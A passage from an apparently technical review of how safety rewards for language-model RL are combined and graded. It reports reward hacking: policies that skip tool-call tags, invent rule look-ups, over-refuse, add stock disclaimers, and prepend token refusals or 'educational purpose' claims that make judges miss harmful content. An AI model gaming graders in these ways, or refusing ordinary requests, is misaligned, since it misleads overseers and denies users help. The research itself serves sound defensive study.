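Under the sum, the unsafe answers score higher than the refusals and have a slightly positive advantage, so the update makes them more likely. Under the product or the gate, no amount of helpfulness can make up for the violation. As a side effect, the gate's larger penalty makes refusals score better than the average rollout.

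Giving safety the larger weight only partly fixes this. With 0.6S + 0.4H, every safe response outscores every unsafe one. But if all eight rollouts in a group are unsafe, the safety term is zero for all of them and the ranking depends only on helpfulness. If H is 0.9 for two of them and 0.3 for the other six, the two most useful harmful answers each get an advantage of +1.73. A smaller weight on helpfulness wouldn't reduce that advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The product and the gate give all eight the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the group, which is clearly better than learning to give more useful harmful answers.

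This lack of a training signal becomes a problem when it is common. Suppose a reward multiplies five pass-or-fail rules, and the policy passes each one 60% of the time, independently. Only 7.8% of rollouts pass all five, and 52% of groups of eight contain no such rollout. If the overall pass rate is 1%, 92% of groups contain none. A sum would score a response that passes four rules above one that passes two, and so lead the policy toward passing all five, whereas a product scores both zero.

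Grading errors also accumulate when the reward multiplies the scores from several checks. If each of four checks independently fails 5% of careful answers by mistake, about 19% of them get zero reward. If short refusals pass every time, this reward pushes the policy back toward refusing.

### Refusals for the wrong reason

A model can correctly refuse a request for the wrong reason, and a reward based only on the answer can't detect this. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) therefore trains a model to write a short structured plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the model's safety training) or leakage (an attempt to extract hidden instructions). It also names an action (answer, refuse or deflect) and lists constraints. Simple programs check whether the plan parses, the label matches the dataset, the action suits the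 request, and the answer follows the action.

Their baseline reward is a weighted sum of five scores: a safe answer, no leaked secrets, a correct plan, usefulness on benign prompts, and format. They describe two shortcuts this allows. A policy can refuse broadly while mislabelling the threat, because a refusal still earns most of the points on a harmful prompt. It can also write a plausible plan that has little to do with its answer, because the plan is scored separately.

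The remedy, called FaithGate, adds a base reward that depends on the plan and the answer together:

- +2 for a correct plan and a safe answer
- −0.5 for an incorrect plan and a safe answer
- −2 for a correct plan and an unsafe answer
- 0 for a malformed plan, or for an incorrect plan and an unsafe answer

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. All the reinforcement-learning runs started from supervised fine-tuning. The free-form variant wrote its reasons in ordinary language instead of writing a plan.

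| Training | Successful attacks | Leaks | Over-refusal | Correct threat label | Answer matches action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.7 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Answer-only reward | 20.5 | 0.9 | 15.6 | – | – |
| Free-form reasons | 18.9 | 0.9 | 9.8 | – | 68.1 |
| Weighted sum | 24.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 58.0 | 65.2 |
| FaithGate | 11.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 72.2 | 80.1 |

FaithGate does better on every measure than the weighted-sum run, which used the same model, data and component scores. The FaithGate figures are means over three runs that varied little.

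The evidence that the weighted sum encouraged the two shortcuts is weaker. The results with it are within three or four points of the supervised model's on every measure, so the policy seems to have learned very little from it. The supervised model already mislabelled threats and refused too often. The answer-only run looks more like gaming, because successful attacks fell by six points while over-refusal rose by nearly as much. Jampani and colleagues illustrate the shortcuts with outputs they constructed to reflect recurrent failures, rather than with recorded rollouts.

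FaithGate's base reward does not quite match its intended ranking, which puts a safe answer with an incorrect plan above a malformed plan, and unsafe answers last. The formula gives −0.5 to a safe answer with an incorrect plan, but 0 to both a malformed plan and an unsafe answer with an incorrect plan. Under the base reward alone, a policy that often mislabels threats would score higher by breaking the format, or even by answering unsafely, than by refusing. The five component scores, which FaithGate still adds to the base reward, have to correct this. They apparently did, since the share of well-formed plans rose from 63% under the weighted sum to 83% with FaithGate.

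Because those components remain, FaithGate combines a gate with a sum, and its effect depends on their relative size. When Jampani and colleagues halved all three non-zero constants, the attack success rate rose back to 24.6%, about the same as for the plain weighted sum, although over-refusal stayed lower at 6.8%. Four other settings, some with larger penalties, gave attack success rates between 11.8% and 12.9%. Each setting was run once. Keeping the components probably also helps, since the policy can still learn from groups in which every plan is malformed.

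Two features of the evaluation favour the trained policies. Training and testing used the same judge prompts and thresholds, so there was no held-out judge. The benign test prompts came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, few of which are likely to resemble attacks. However, a second judge configuration agreed with the first on 86% of 150 sampled items and ranked the models in the same order.

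### Rules that look for a tag

Pattern checks take little compute and are consistent, but a policy can sometimes avoid the pattern and keep the behaviour. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents (models that call external software) in a simulated environment. An agent should refuse a malicious request and call no tools. The first rule penalised any output containing the tag that marks a tool call. The researchers found that, with only that rule in place, the model could still try to invoke the tool while leaving out the tag.

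They then trained a classifier to recognise refusals and multiplied the reward by its output, 0 or 1. A response to a malicious request now earned the reward only if it contained no tool-call tag and clearly refused. To get the total reward, they multiplied this result by the results of two structural checks, which tested whether the output ended with the proper end marker and whether every reasoning tag had its partner.

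On the researchers' set of malicious requests, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.9 to 99.2 and the 14-billion-parameter agent's from 5.6 to 97.3. Scores on ASB, a public benchmark, rose less, from 15.3 to 69.9 for the smaller agent and from 31.9 to 88.8 for the larger. Since DeepSeek's model generated both the training prompts and the researchers' malicious test, the near-perfect scores may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of prompt. Sha and colleagues give no rate for the missing tags and no results without the refusal classifier, so readers can't tell how much that condition contributed. In principle, the condition could also allow a response that refuses and then attempts the call without tags.

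Their rule for benign requests, as written, has a similar gap. It rewards an agent that makes at least one tool call, makes only calls that parse and have a name and arguments, and does not stop to ask for confirmation. It does not require the right tool or the right arguments. On the researchers' own utility test, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 56.0 to 97.0. On BFCL-Live, part of a public benchmark for accurate tool calls, its score fell from 75.2 to 54.7, and the larger agent's fell from 74.8 to 32.2. Sha and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minor and do not examine its cause. A policy that had learned to make well-formed calls without reliably choosing the right tool or arguments would produce this pattern, but so might other side effects of training.

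A model can also imitate the required procedure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, give a reasoning model a tool for looking up safety rules, so that it can consult them only when a request seems to need it. In tests before any training, Qwen3 models sometimes invented rules and wrote as if they had looked them up. The training reward sets such responses to zero:

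R = P_h × P_f × (R_s + R_c − P_r)

P_h is 0 for an invented look-up, and P_f penalises broken format. Inside the brackets, R_s rewards safety, R_c rewards complying with harmless requests that look sensitive, and P_r subtracts 0.4 for each faulty look-up. P_h and P_f multiply the whole sum, but safety is only one term in it. For a harmless prompt that looks sensitive, a safe answer earns R_s = 0.5 and a compliant one earns R_c = 1. A safe refusal therefore scores 0.5, while an unsafe but compliant answer would score 1 as the paper defines the terms. This may seldom matter in practice, because such prompts rarely call for dangerous content.

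Real look-ups caused a different problem. The policy consulted the rules more and more often during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that if rollouts with look-ups outnumber direct answers and earn about the same reward, more of the update favors look-ups. Training may reinforce stock refusals in the same way. To correct this, the researchers multiply each advantage by a weight that falls as its type of rollout becomes more common in the group. In the simplest setting, if six of eight rollouts use the tool, those six get a weight of 0.67 and the other two get a weight of 2, so both types have equal total influence.

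Before this stage, the supervised version of Qwen3-4B gave safe responses to 96.0% of harmful prompts on average and refused 16.3% of harmless ones. Afterwards, it gave safe responses to 98.9% of harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of harmless ones. The evaluation judge came from the same Qwen3Guard family as the safety reward, so it was not an independent check.

### Cues in the prompt

A policy can also base its refusals on a feature of the prompt that does not make the request harmful. Rules about the response will not reveal this if the feature and harm always occur together in training. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two such features. One is the chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that surround a user's request. The other is vocabulary, since words such as "exploit" can trigger a refusal whatever the user wants.

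They tested the second with 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones that reused the same sensitive words. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained with plain GRPO resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also failed to help with 94.7% of the harmless ones. For the template, they removed the markers and measured how far the model's defence rate dropped. The average drop grew from 1.2 points before GRPO to 6.5 after it. In the 14-billion-parameter version, removing the markers slightly raised the defence rate before GRPO but lowered it by 11.7 points afterwards. Qwen3-4B's rate already dropped by 13.8 points before GRPO, and the drop hardly changed after it, so reinforcement learning did not create the dependence on the markers in every model.

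Over the first 40 training steps, reward and over-refusal both rose quickly and the template gap widened. From step 40 to about step 100, the gap narrowed, but over-refusal kept rising even though the reward was already close to its maximum. After that, nearly all rollouts earned full marks and the updates shrank, which left the over-refusal in place.

The reward in these experiments is a product of a judge's score and a format score. GPT-4o serves as the judge, with separate prompts for harmful and harmless requests:

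- **Harmful requests.** The response earns 0.5 if the reasoning is safe and 0.5 if the answer is safe. An unsafe request requires an explicit refusal. If the reasoning is empty or does not analyse the request, the total is zero.
- **Harmless requests.** The response earns 0.5 for a helpful, safe answer and 0.5 for recognising both the harmless intent and why the request might look risky. A refusal scores zero, and so does any response with harmful content.

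Giving zero for missing analysis blocks the empty reasoning that Kim and colleagues saw when their warm-up data allowed it. But the harmful-request score adds its two halves, so an unsafe answer after clean reasoning can still earn 0.5. For harmless requests, a helpful answer with no remark about sensitivity gets only half marks, which creates an incentive to add warnings. The evaluation counts a response with an unwarranted safety warning as a false refusal, so the reward partly conflicts with it.

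The format score is the product of two checks. The first uses a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to require that the output begin with a properly closed reasoning section. The other uses a second judge prompt to detect runaway repetition, sentences that break off into unrelated text, and gibberish, while exempting long but coherent reasoning and ordinary polite refusals. Failing either check reduces the whole reward to zero, so a policy cannot offset broken text with a high safety score.

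None of these checks removes the two cues, so Liu and colleagues also change the training. To weaken the link with vocabulary, they mask the tokens (words or word fragments) of a harmful prompt one at a time and measure how much the refusal probability changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request using the most influential tokens. To weaken the link with the template, they hide its tokens from the model's attention and train the model to give the same response without them. They apply the second step only to rollouts that score above 0.8, to exclude half-safe ones.

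With both changes, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 31.0% of harmless prompts across three test sets, down from 74.3% under plain GRPO. Its defence rate fell from 99.9% to 97.1%, and the drop after removing the template shrank from 6.5 points to 3.6. TARS, retrained for comparison, refused only 12.3% of the harmless prompts but had a defence rate of 79.0%.

The new harmless prompts account for nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal. Without them, the rate was 70.0% even with the template training, while the prompts alone reduced it to 28.7%. All the harmless prompts in the training pool came from this step, so the run without them presumably never used the judge prompt that scores refusals as zero.

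## Disclaimers, apologies and length as ways to a higher score

A policy can also raise its safety reward by adding wording that doesn't change how harmful an answer is. It can open with an apology, end with a helpline number, or just write more. Once a policy has learned one of these additions, it can use it on almost any prompt.

### Stock phrases in trained policies

Anthropic found phrases of this kind in chat models in 2022. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method in which a language model read one of 16 written principles and two responses to the same harmful prompt, then picked the less harmful response. Anthropic trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used its score as the reward.

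After too much training, the policies responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or answered most of them with the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly said no and explained why. It then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more. One of the principles favours what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, which might explain the warmth, but the paper doesn't trace the phrases to any particular principle.

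These policies almost never gave evasive answers, so the boilerplate was a separate problem from blanket refusal. They weren't reasoning models, though Anthropic did try step-by-step reasoning in the model that compared the responses.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, show more extreme cases, again without reasoning models. They trained four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The reward model had been trained on Anthropic's human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked how to put food out for wild deer, a policy trained on this reward refused, warned against harmful behaviour, brought up substance use, and then repeated its advice to seek help and support in a loop. When asked how to embezzle money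 unnoticed, a policy sensibly refused, but then recommended crisis hotlines and a suicide-prevention line, and gave nearly the same paragraph twice. When a KL penalty was added to training with the same reward model, the responses were ordinary tips on feeding deer and a short refusal to help with embezzlement.

Miao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the failure, so we can't tell from them how common it was. GPT-4's comparisons of the policies with their starting models give broader evidence, since it rated the policies much worse late in training than earlier. The policies were also more prone to hacking on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts. A reward model that gives a high score to the same advice repeated over and over probably favours both cautious vocabulary and length, but we can't tell from the examples how much each one raises the score.

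The closest evidence from reasoning models is the false-refusal count by Liu and colleagues, described above, which combines answers that carry unwarranted safety warnings with outright refusals. The argument that reasoning models will learn to add boilerplate therefore depends mostly on how graders react to it and how the reinforcement learning update works.

### Changing the surface and keeping the content

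Researchers can test a grader directly by changing the surface of a response but not its content, then comparing the verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, did this with 11 judges and 4,606 responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. They paired each response with an altered copy and asked the judge to pick the safer one or declare a tie, which was always the correct answer.

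The alterations were an apology at the start, a made-up source, a friendly offer of further help at the end, and longer wording with the same meaning. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won, minus the percentage it lost. The last column comes from a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models. It gives the change in one model's win rate, in percentage points, when the researchers added an apology to all of that model's responses.

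| Judge | Apology | Made-up source | Friendly ending | Longer wording | Apology, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −10 | −14 | −25 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −4 | 0 | −14 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | −7 | +2 | −9 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −16 | +10 | −12 | +10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −4 | −17 | −5 | +4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | −19 | +5 | +8 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +12 |
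| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | −9 | +2 | −22 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | −3 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | −4 | +8 | −8 |

Given two copies of a response, one with an apology added at the start, GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the copy with the apology as safer. The effect was much smaller when the two responses also differed in other ways. Rollouts for one prompt tend to grow more alike during training, so the near-identical pairs may better show what happens late in a run. However, these judges compared responses side by side, and a judge that scores one response at a time might give both copies the same score.

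Longer wording rarely raised scores. Most judges showed no preference or scored it lower, and in the realistic test it changed no win rate by more than 2.5 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found a stronger preference for length because the longer responses in those studies could also differ in quality. On this evidence, a policy gains little from padding an answer if its reward comes from a judge asked only about safety. However, Command R wrote the longer versions, which may have affected the scores it and Command R Plus gave.

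Agreement with human raters doesn't reveal these biases. The judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of the pairs. Larger models agreed more often but were no less sensitive to apologies in the near-identical pairs. If most of the safe responses in a test set begin with an apology, a judge can score well by recognising the apology.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four classifiers built for safety. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. Stories caused the most missed harm:

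- HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of harmful responses, up from 12%.
- ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%.
- WildGuard, one of the held-out judges in the Qwen experiment, missed 12%, up from 2%.
- Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before, but wrongly flagged 18% of harmless responses, up from 12%.

Bullet points made all four classifiers slightly more accurate. The samples are small, and WildGuard's increase amounts to five responses.

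Eiras and colleagues also ran attacks that padded harmful responses with harmless text. WildGuard classified every harmful response as safe under two of these attacks, and HarmBench's classifier missed 94% of them with the longest padding. A policy is unlikely to produce such padding by chance, but a paragraph of helpline advice after harmful content is a mild version of it.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent and stricter test in *Style Over Substance*. They added a fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful replies, without changing a byte of the reply itself. The table shows the percentage of correct "unsafe" verdicts that this changed to "safe" for five of their eight judges. Two of the five are GPT-4o mini with different instructions. The general instructions define unsafe content and warn against judging by tone. The content-only instructions are shorter and tell the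 judge to look only for specific, usable harmful content.

| Added text | GPT-4o mini, general | GPT-4o mini, content-only | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer before | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Ethical reflection before | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Show of safety reasoning before | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moralising remark after | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
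| Claim of educational purpose before | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Token refusal before | 19.9 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The researchers also had most of the judges score the same unaltered reply three times to see how often verdicts changed by chance. GPT-4o mini's verdicts changed 0.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for a token refusal. The smaller effects of disclaimers and reflections are less certain, and Zhou and colleagues call them suggestive.

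Some additions made judges stricter. When harmful replies ended with a moralising remark, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 that it had previously missed, and it missed no new ones. Claude flagged ten more harmful replies when they opened with a disclaimer. A policy trained against either judge could therefore learn to leave such remarks out.

The most effective phrase also depends on the grader. A claim of educational purpose fooled Llama Guard 4 about 12 times as often as it fooled GPT-4o mini, while a token refusal worked better on GPT-4o mini. With the educational claim, Llama Guard 4's verdict flipped on all three repeats for 11.9% of replies. A policy can learn to exploit repeatable errors like these.

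Zhou and colleagues used small or mid-sized general models as judges and tested them on replies from four older models, so their rates may not hold for the graders in current training runs. But one guard model was nearly immune, which shows that this weakness isn't inherent in automated grading.

### From a small bias to a habit

Suppose a grader adds 0.02 to the score of any answer that contains a disclaimer. If eight answers would otherwise score the same and three have a disclaimer, GRPO gives those three an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. The size of the bonus doesn't matter here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

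Real answers usually differ in other ways too, and early in training those differences affect the scores much more than the disclaimer does. The next table assumes that half of the answers in a group have the disclaimer and that having it is unrelated to an answer's other qualities. The left column shows what the standard deviation of the scores would be if only those other qualities affected them.

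| Spread from other qualities | Average advantage with disclaimer | Average advantage without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.01 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

In the table, the incentive to add a disclaimer grows twentyfold as the answers become equal in every other respect. Training also favors the disclaimer on every prompt, while the other qualities that make an answer better vary from prompt to prompt. This would explain why over-trained models start using stock phrases, as they did in *Constitutional AI*, but the table is only an analogy for Anthropic's runs, which predate GRPO.

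Once every rollout contains the disclaimer, the bonus cancels out, and only the KL penalty discourages it. In the calculation used earlier for refusals, a bonus d multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(d/β). If the starting model adds the disclaimer to 1% of its answers, a bonus of 0.02 raises that to only about 1.6% when β is 0.04. When β is 0.001, the same bonus multiplies the odds by almost 500 million, so nearly every answer contains the disclaimer.

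A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can't give a bonus of 0.02, but it can make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose four of eight harmful rollouts in a group open with a token refusal. If the grader flags all eight, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. If it wrongly passes each of the four with probability 19.9%, the rate for GPT-4o mini, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 59%. If only one gets through, its advantage is +2.65, and the update makes the policy more likely to put a refusal in front of harmful content. GPT-4o mini's actual errors clustered by subject. It passed 44% of sexual content and none of the 17 replies about malware.

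Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct models with an extreme reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. These models take images and text and are not trained as reasoning models. A larger model classified 48% to 53% of their outputs as reward hacking after training with GRPO, and 67% to 68% after training with RLOO, a related algorithm. With DAPO, another variant, the rate was 67.2% for the model with 2 billion parameters and 45.5% for the one with 8 billion.

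Yao and colleagues explain GRPO's lower rate by its normalisation, which dilutes extreme rewards, and the arithmetic supports them. In its plain form, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one rollout in eight uses the phrase, its advantage is +6 under RLOO and +2.65 under GRPO. But if one of eight otherwise equal answers has a disclaimer worth 0.02, its advantage is only +0.02 under RLOO and still +2.65 under GRPO. GRPO may therefore be safer than RLOO when a reward is crude and oversized, but worse when an ordinary judge has small biases.

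### Length from the judge and length from the loss

The training loss can change the length of answers even when length has no effect on the judge's scores, so an increase in length during training doesn't prove that the judge gives long answers higher scores.

The GRPO loss in *DeepSeekMath* weights rollouts equally and averages over the tokens in each one, so each token in a rollout of L tokens gets a weight of A/L, where A is the advantage. Suppose a 50-token refusal and a 500-token careful answer are both safe and both have an advantage of +0.58. Each token of the refusal gets a weight of 0.0116, and each token of the careful answer gets 0.00116. The opening words largely decide whether a response becomes a refusal, and the refusal's opening words get ten times as much reinforcement as the careful answer's, even though both responses got the same score.

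When the advantage is negative, dividing a rollout's summed loss by its length favours longer answers. With an advantage of −1.73, a harmful answer of 200 tokens gets a penalty of about 0.009 per token, and one of 2,000 tokens gets only about 0.0009. The loss therefore tends to shorten successful outputs and lengthen failures, whereas a judge that favours length makes successful outputs longer. Dividing every rollout's summed loss by the same number removes the length bias in the loss but not in the judge.

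A reasoning trace reduces the first imbalance. If a 50-token refusal and a 500-token careful answer each follow a 450-token trace, the rollouts are 500 and 950 tokens long, and the ratio of their lengths falls from ten to 1.9. A policy that stops reasoning before it refuses restores the larger ratio.

In helpfulness training, a reward that favors length can make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), plain GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper attributes the increase to a length-biased reward, which the policy could raise by writing unnecessarily long responses.

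The bias can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. A developer who penalises length because they assume every reward model favours it could make the bias of these newer models worse.

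In a reasoning model, the extra length may also be in the reasoning trace, which the judge isn't shown. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA reasoning model, describes rapid growth in length during training on comparisons of final answers. Most of the growth was in the trace, so the report doesn't class it as reward hacking. A judge's preference for long answers can't directly explain growth there. The loss might explain it, or longer reasoning might have produced better answers.

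### Correcting for length

None of the experiments described here tested a correction for style or length on a reasoning model trained with a safety reward. The results come from helpfulness and mathematics training, from chat models without reasoning traces, and from tests of graders outside training.

Length corrections have the best results. The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards relative to the group. Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the method kept its answers to an average of 1,178 tokens. Answers grew at first during training, then shrank as performance levelled off.

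NVIDIA's method gives a bonus to the shorter responses in each group, with separate weights for the trace and the answer. Only high-quality responses can earn an extra bonus for conciseness, so that a policy can't gain from short, poor answers. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a similar rule for mathematics, comparing the length of each correct solution with the average for correct solutions in its group. This shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses considerably and left its performance nearly unchanged.

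Developers can also correct the reward model. *CoLD* (2025) subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the score of each step in a mathematical solution, and trains a separate module to estimate subtler effects of verbose style. *One Bias After Another* reports a correction that removes an existing reward model's length bias. The correction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% without hurting it on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its original accuracy had come from a preference for length rather than any ability to recognise correct solutions.

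Under a safety reward, a length correction could push the policy towards refusing. Suppose four short refusals and four longer, careful answers are all safe and all earn 1. Equal rewards give the policy no training signal, but even a tiny bonus for shortness would give the refusals an advantage of about +1 and the careful answers about −1. Restricting the bonus to high-scoring responses doesn't help, because a one-line refusal gets the full score when the reward measures only harmlessness. The developer could leave out the length term on safety prompts or compare lengths only among responses of the same kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure to others.

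### Correcting for style

The obvious way to correct a bias toward apologies is to balance the preference data so that harmful responses contain apologies as often as safe ones do. A reward model trained on such data couldn't use apologies to distinguish the two. DeepSeek did something similar in its helpfulness data by balancing length between preferred and rejected responses. None of the works discussed here reports measured results for matching safety data by apologies, disclaimers or tone.

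Miao and colleagues instead change how the reward model learns. Their model, InfoRM, passes each response through an information bottleneck, a compressed internal representation that should keep what predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The representation also helps them detect hacked responses.

GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM to policies trained with several alternatives. The table shows the results for prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won, then the percentage it lost; the rest were ties. The ensemble averages the scores of several reward models.

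| Model | Against standard reward | Against standard reward with KL penalty | Against ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 54.3 / 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 52.7 / 11.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.6 / 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 49.6 / 19.9 |

InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model, but a plain KL penalty did slightly better than InfoRM on two of the four models. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, InfoRM won 62% to 71% of comparisons against the KL penalty. With an added penalty for responses with unusual internal representations, InfoRM also beat the KL penalty on the harmlessness prompts for all four models. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge here, because models in its family strongly favoured apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test.

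InfoRM was more accurate than the standard reward model mainly on data unlike its training set. On four benchmarks from other sources, it was more accurate for all four language models. On Reward Bench, for example, the Llama 2 version of InfoRM was right 68.7% of the time, against 64.9% for the standard model. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the gap for Llama 2 was only 72.7% to 72.3%, and InfoRM was slightly less accurate for Mistral and Qwen2.5. A developer who checked only those held-out comparisons would have seen little reason to prefer InfoRM for three of the four models.

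The ensembles helped less than the KL penalty on these prompts, probably because reward models that learn from the same data share biases. Judges from different companies can share biases too. Nine of the 11 judges in *Safer or Luckier?* favoured apologies, and the average preference across all 11 is +46.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also built a smaller jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which decided by majority vote. They chose judges that were individually accurate or robust, or whose biases offset each other. This jury was less sensitive than most single judges and the other juries, but apologies and position still affected it. Two of its three members strongly prefer apologies, so they can outvote the third.

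Better instructions gave the largest measured improvement for a single judge. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the content-only instructions cut GPT-4o mini's errors after a token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. The general instructions had already warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe, so the warning alone wasn't enough. These experiments don't show that the improvement survives training, when a policy can search for phrases the new instructions don't cover.

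Instructions may also work less well when they conflict with what a model already treats as unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but mostly kept their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing one. Ignoring tone is probably a smaller change for a judge than accepting answers it considers dangerous.

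Anthropic tried several remedies for boilerplate and judged most of them by reading samples. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreactive or accusatory responses seemed to help, as did using all 16 principles instead of one. The model that reasoned step by step produced labels that were almost always close to 0 or 1. Limiting these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 made the policies' responses less extreme.

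In the usual formula for preference models, if the probability that one response beats another is p, the difference between their scores is log(p/(1 − p)). That difference is 4.6 when p is 99% but only 0.4 when p is 60%, so under this limit no single comparison can teach the model to add much to the score for a stock phrase. The limit might help less with GRPO, which rescales the differences within each group anyway.

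A developer could also penalise stock phrases directly. Mu and colleagues partly did this in their rules for chat models, which ranked a refusal that lectures the user below a plain one, but they didn't measure that rule's effect separately. A penalty on exact phrases would encourage the model to paraphrase them, just as Sha and colleagues' agents could leave out the tag that the first rule checked for.

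The penalty is also hard to set. If a disclaimer adds 0.02 to the score and the penalty is 0.01, an answer with the disclaimer still always scores higher than an otherwise equal answer without it. A penalty of 0.03 reverses the order, but the policy may then also drop warnings that users need, such as the one about mixing household cleaners. GRPO magnifies any remaining difference, so a penalty that roughly cancels the bias isn't enough. A grader that checks whether a warning fits the request would avoid this problem, but it would have to judge the warning's content, not just its presence.

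## Harmful reasoning behind a safe final answer

A reasoning model can work through a dangerous request in its trace and then refuse in its final answer. If the safety reward scores only the final answer, this rollout gets the same score as a refusal with harmless reasoning.

The table shows a hypothetical group of eight rollouts for one harmful request, with their GRPO advantages under an answer-only reward.

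| Rollouts | Reasoning trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Harmless | Refusal | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Harmful | Refusal | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Harmful | Harmful | 0 | −1.73 |

When a refusal follows harmful reasoning, both receive the same advantage, so the update makes both more likely. But the two rollouts with harmful answers contain similar reasoning, and the update makes them much less likely. The average advantage over all five harmful traces is −0.35. So even a reward that ignores the trace discourages harmful reasoning here, because such reasoning sometimes leads to a harmful answer.

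How strongly it does so depends on that link. Let c be the share of rollouts with harmless traces, p_c the probability that a harmless trace ends in a safe answer, and p_h the same probability for a harmful trace. With σ as the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the average advantage of a harmful trace is

A_h = c(p_h − p_c) / σ

The policy can raise its reward by reasoning harmlessly more often, or by learning to refuse after harmful reasoning. Learning to refuse late raises p_h, the probability of a safe answer after harmful reasoning. As p_h approaches p_c, the probability of a safe answer after harmless reasoning, the training pressure against harmful reasoning disappears. Once every answer in a group is safe, the group gives no training signal, whatever the traces contain.

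The formula doesn't determine whether the policy first learns to refuse after harmful reasoning or to reason harmlessly. It may learn the late refusal first, because that changes only the answer, whereas harmless reasoning needs different text from early in the trace, but only experiments can settle this.

### Who can see the harmful text

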